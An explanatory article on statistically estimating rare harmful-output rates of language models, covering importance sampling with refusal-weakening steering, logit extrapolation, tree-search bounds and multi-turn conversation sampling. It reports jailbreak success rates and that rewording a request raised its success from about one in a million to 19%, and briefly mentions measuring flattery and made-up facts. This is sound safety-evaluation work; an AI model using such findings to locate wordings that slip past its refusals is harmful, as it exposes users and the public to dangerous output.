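Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs of one request under one configuration. In an example from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and so produces one harmful output a day on average. The test would need as many runs as this model receives queries in three days. This example assumes every query is of the risky kind. If only one in 10,000 is, the same traffic would produce a harmful output about once in 27 years.

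Measuring a rate takes many more runs than bounding it, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(np) for n runs with success probability p. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 successes, which takes about 100 million runs at a rate of one in a million.

Spreading the runs over many requests bounds only the average success probability across those requests. If 0.5% of the requests in a population always succeed and the rest never do, a test of 300 randomly chosen requests, with one run each, has a 22% chance of finding no successes.

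### Harm that appears only after thousands of runs

Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set, without a jailbreak. For each request, they generated one response with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and then 10,000 at temperature 1. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

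| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False positives accumulate over this many responses and could account for part of the right-hand column. If the judge made independent errors at the same rate on every model and request, Olmo's low figure means that rate could be no higher than about 0.002%. Errors this rare could explain at most about 18 points of any model's figure. But judges' error rates do vary between models, so this doesn't prove that the other successes are real.

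This experiment took over 3 million responses per model. Importance sampling aims to estimate the same probabilities with far fewer.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, the proposal, which produces harmful responses more often than the target. It then corrects for the difference. Each harmful response y gets the weight

w(y) = (probability of y under the target)/(probability of y under the proposal),

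and the estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of responses drawn, harmful or not. The estimate is correct on average provided that the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

An invented example shows when this works well. Suppose the target has only two possible harmful responses, A and B.

| Harmful response | Probability under target | Probability under proposal | Weight |
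|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 |

If A were the only harmful response, 1,000 draws from the proposal would contain about 200 copies of it. The estimate would be 200 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.01%, with a relative standard error of about 6%. Sampling from the target would take about 2.5 million runs to reach that precision.

Adding B raises the true rate to 0.04% and makes the estimate unreliable. With 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 0.01%, a quarter of the true rate, yet the error estimated from the sample's weights is still only 6%. If B appears once, it adds 0.3 percentage points, and the estimate is nearly eight times the true rate. Averaging over many repetitions of the experiment would give the right rate, even though almost every individual estimate would be wrong.

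Long responses make extreme weights more likely, because the weight of a response is the product of one probability ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1. If the weight's logarithm is roughly normally distributed, the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many harmful responses as with equal weights for the same precision. With a standard deviation of 0.15 per token, the factor is about 8,000. A good proposal therefore has to produce harmful responses more often than the target does, but otherwise stay close to it.

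### Building an unsafe proposal

Angell and colleagues create their proposals by applying activation steering to the target model, which changes its internal activations as it writes. For harmful requests, they weaken the direction associated with refusal. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but also moves the proposal further from the target.

Two further settings limit the weights. The proposal can mix in a share α of the target's probabilities at every token, so that no token's ratio exceeds 1/α. It can also switch to the target completely after t tokens, which makes every later ratio 1. Together, these settings keep the weight of any response to at most (1/α)^t. With α = 0.5 and t = 10, for example, no weight can exceed 1,024.

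To choose the settings, the researchers sample responses to 10% of the requests from various proposals. They then pick the proposal closest to the ideal one, which would produce only harmful responses, each in proportion to its probability under the target. They use that proposal for every request.

On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 importance samples mostly agreed with the brute-force rates from 10,000 ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 harmless prompts for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

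The brute-force rates are a weak check on the rarest cases. Ten successes in 10,000 runs give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out every request with no brute-force successes. With 10,000 runs, a request with a true rate of one in 100,000 is included only if it succeeds at least once, which makes its brute-force rate at least ten times too high.

Yet the method also returns much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. Ordinary sampling can't feasibly check whether that estimate is right or whether the proposal missed a more common kind of harmful response, like B in the example. The evidence supports treating estimates far below one in 10,000 as provisional. Running several different proposals would help, since a large disagreement would mean that at least one had missed something.

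The method also needs the target's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models but an outside evaluator with only a chat interface can't. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might work with access to output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's response.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, proposed in 2026, also uses a less safe version of the target, but replaces the weights with a fitted line. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The method blends the two models' scores:

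blended logits = α × target's logits + (1 − α) × less safe model's logits.

The evaluator measures how often the blend complies at values of α where compliance is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1, where the blend is the target.

Suppose the compliance rate is 40% at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. Each step divides the rate by four, so three more steps give about 0.04% for the target. With 100 runs at each value, however, the evaluator could easily see one success or four at α = 0.7. The forecast would then be about 0.005% or 0.12%, a 25-fold range. Testing more values of α would narrow that range, provided the line is straight. The method's developers found it roughly straight for compliance rates below 50%, but they have no theory that guarantees it.

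Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. The test used only those of 200 HarmBench requests with which the target model never complied in 100 runs. The task was to tell which of these would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs. The method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs, and better than importance sampling did.

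This result shows how well the methods rank requests, not how accurately they estimate probabilities. If every estimate were ten times too low, the ranking would be the same. The importance sampling in this comparison also used the less safe model alone as its proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

A reader objected that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the target gives one kind of harmful response once in a million runs and another kind once in 100,000, while the less safe model gives only the first kind. Blending in more of the less safe model makes the first kind more common, so the line gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true total is 11 times higher. Importance sampling has the same weakness, though a proposal that includes some of the target can occasionally produce the second kind. The reader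 suggested capping how far a blend can raise any token's probability above the target's, which would stop one kind of failure from crowding out the others.

### Rare events without access to the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into several more common ones, using only prompts and responses. The evaluator samples prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and makes small random changes to them to get new prompts whose responses also meet that severity cutoff. Each repetition raises the cutoff. The estimated probability of the rare event is the product of the shares of prompts that met each cutoff.

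For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the rare event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The intermediate thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. At each level, 10% of the prompts passed the threshold, and about 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%, from 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would have produced about one that long.

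The study covers overlong and repetitive output, not harmful content. Length increases gradually, so it can measure the search's progress, whereas a judge might give every refusal a score of 0, even when the request was close to succeeding. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias the estimate. Misuse tests would need a judge that can measure partial progress.

The paper's probabilities also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Each prompt is a string of tokens generated from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second model. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of a small Qwen model. Both estimates can be right because they describe different distributions of prompts, though the paper notes that neither distribution matches what real users send.

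The method's average estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in the four cases compared. The paper claims accuracy only within the range that these comparisons cover.

### An exact lower bound for one request

The methods above give estimates that may be wrong by an unknown amount. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound that is guaranteed to hold for a given model, request, judge and set of decoding settings.

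One method treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a partial response is the product of its token probabilities. Once the judge labels a partial response harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too. The search adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds, which gives a lower bound on the true rate. If it finds two separate branches with probabilities of 1 and 3 in 10 million, the true rate is at least 4 in 10 million. The search uses the model's activations to decide which branches to explore first. If it chooses poorly, the bound is lower but still valid.

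The next table shows results for one request to Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens and each token drawn from the ten most probable. The upper bounds come from ordinary sampling, which produced no harmful responses.

| Temperature | Exact lower bound | 95% upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.8% |
| 0.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9% |
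| 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

Even at temperature 1.0, the upper bound is over 100,000 times the lower one. The true rate could be negligible or high enough for an attacker to succeed within a few dozen attempts. Comparing the lower bounds also doesn't show which temperatures have higher success rates, because a higher bound may only mean that the search found more branches.

Nazeri and colleagues say the harmful responses they found show that the model cannot be certified as safe, but that follows only if safety means a harmful response has zero probability. For a different request to Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, the lower bound on that probability was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true rate, a billion attempts a day would produce one success in about 120 years.

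The judge also limits what the result shows. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words, and a response counted as harmful if it mentioned any of them. The bound is exact for that definition, but the definition may not match whether a response would help an attacker.

*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a related search for a single jailbreak response that is sufficiently probable. Finding one proves that such a response exists. If the search finds none, there could still be one in the part of the tree of possible responses that it didn't explore.

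### How many responses until the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many times a model must respond to a prompt to produce an unsafe response. They call this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If responses are independent and each has probability p of being unsafe, T averages 1/p. For a prompt with p = 0.1%, the average is 1,000, but the chance of an unsafe response within the first 105 is about 10%.

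The aim is a lower bound L for each new prompt such that T is at least L for 90% of prompts. A prompt that gives no unsafe response in 100 tries shows only that T is above 100. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, so the authors adapt methods from survival analysis:

1. Train a model on one set of prompts to predict low quantiles of T, such as the number of responses that T falls below 10% of the time.
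2. Choose some prompts from a second set at random and sample each up to its predicted quantile.
3. Weight each result by one over the prompt's chance of selection, and estimate how often T falls below the prediction.
4. Use the highest quantile level at which this happens for no more than 10% of prompts.

The evaluator must set the selection chances before seeing any responses in the second set. Prompts with longer predicted times take more responses to test, and the paper chooses the chances that minimise the average weight for a given budget. Each chance below 100% is then proportional to one over the square root of the predicted time, so a prompt predicted to need four times as many responses gets half the chance.

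The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, 99,442 prompts that can lead to toxic text, and about 30 million responses. The share of prompts with T at or above the bound stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. The labels came from an automatic classifier, so the bounds predict when that classifier will flag a response.

The formal guarantee is looser than the measured result. It subtracts a margin that depends on the largest weight and the number of prompts in the second set. For a guarantee with a 95% chance of holding, about 20,000 prompts and a largest weight of 10, the guaranteed coverage is only about 72%. It rises to 87% if the largest weight is 1.

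The 90% is also an average over prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were jailbreaks, the bound could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of prompts overall. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% may not apply to a group of prompts selected for their high or low bounds. Their guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones, but attackers have no reason to draw their prompts from that distribution. The guarantee holds even if responses to the same prompt depend on each other, whereas the rule of three requires independent responses.

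### Bounds for a distribution of conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, bound the chance that a random multi-turn conversation produces a catastrophic response, such as help with a chemical weapon. Their framework, C3LLM, starts with a graph of possible queries, with links between queries of similar meaning. It then generates conversations in one of three ways:

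- Random node: each query comes from anywhere in the graph.
- Graph path: each query is linked to the one before. In one version, the last query must come from a chosen set of harmful ones.
- Adaptive with rejection: the next query tends to move closer to the harmful goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

The evaluator samples independent conversations, judges them, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate. A summary of the work, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest of the models tested, while Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 were the riskiest. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval's lower bound exceeded 70% on cybercrime under one distribution.

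A high lower bound is useful evidence because it shows that an attacker can succeed without searching for a good conversation. A low upper bound is much less useful as evidence of safety, because an attacker needs only one sequence of queries that works. With 100 queries and five turns, there are up to 10 billion possible sequences. If all were equally likely, an upper bound of 1% would still allow 100 million of them to succeed every time.

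*BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds on each prompt's risk that hold with certainty, then uses 300 sampled prompts per task to estimate what share of all prompts exceed a risk limit. In a test of whether five models would reveal leaked email addresses, the limit was a 10% chance per prompt. The models' intervals overlapped, so the test couldn't show which one leaked least. Although the bounds for single prompts were exact, 300 prompts were too few to give a precise estimate for the whole distribution.

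### How the methods compare

All of these methods rely on the judge's labels or on an automatic score used instead. The table lists the other main assumption that can fail for each method.

| Method | Access needed | Quantity estimated | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Responses only | Upper bound on p after no successes | Runs are independent with the same p |
| Importance sampling with steering | Model weights | p for one request | The proposal often produces the target's main kinds of harm |
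| Logit Path Extrapolation | Token scores from the target and a less safe version | p for one request | The log rate stays linear up to the target |
| Splitting into levels | Responses and a graded score | Chance of a severe response over generated prompts | The score rises gradually and has few ties |
| Exact tree search | Token probabilities and activations | Lower bound on p for one request | A harmful partial response stays harmful |
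| Time-to-unsafe-sampling | Responses only, for many prompts | Number of responses before the first failure | New prompts resemble the calibration prompts |
| C3LLM | Responses only | Interval for the success rate of random conversations | Attackers choose conversations as the graph does |

An outside evaluator of a hosted model can use only methods that require nothing beyond the model's responses. Among these, the rule of three and C3LLM require about as many runs as ordinary sampling to bound a very low success rate.

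### Bounds do not carry over to other settings

Slightly rewording a request can change its success probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the most successful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the top rewordings produced harmful responses after far fewer samples. Even a correct upper bound of one in 100,000 for the original wording would therefore not have indicated the risk from someone who phrased the request differently.

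They then used the estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. From their description, they appear to have split the rewordings individually at random, which would make the test easier because nearly every request would have versions in both groups. The result therefore supports predictions for new wordings of known requests more than for new requests.

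A bound on the average success rate in a test can also give a bound for an attacker who uses a different distribution of conversations, but a looser one. If the average success rate over the tested conversations is at most b, and the attacker is at most c times as likely as the test to use any given conversation, then the attacker's success rate is at most c × b. Suppose the test drew equally from 500 configurations and gave a bound of 1%. For an attacker who always uses the same configuration, c is 500 and the bound becomes 500%, which is uninformative because no success rate can exceed 100%. Five of the 500 configurations could succeed every time without breaking the original bound.

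To show that every configuration's success rate is below 1%, the evaluator has to test each one. Having 95% confidence in all 500 bounds together allows an error probability of 0.01% for each, which requires about 920 runs per configuration without a success, or 460,000 in total. This result covers only one request and those 500 configurations. An emulator could reduce the number of runs, but its bound would depend on how smoothly success rates vary between configurations. If every run failed, the data would provide almost no information about that variation.
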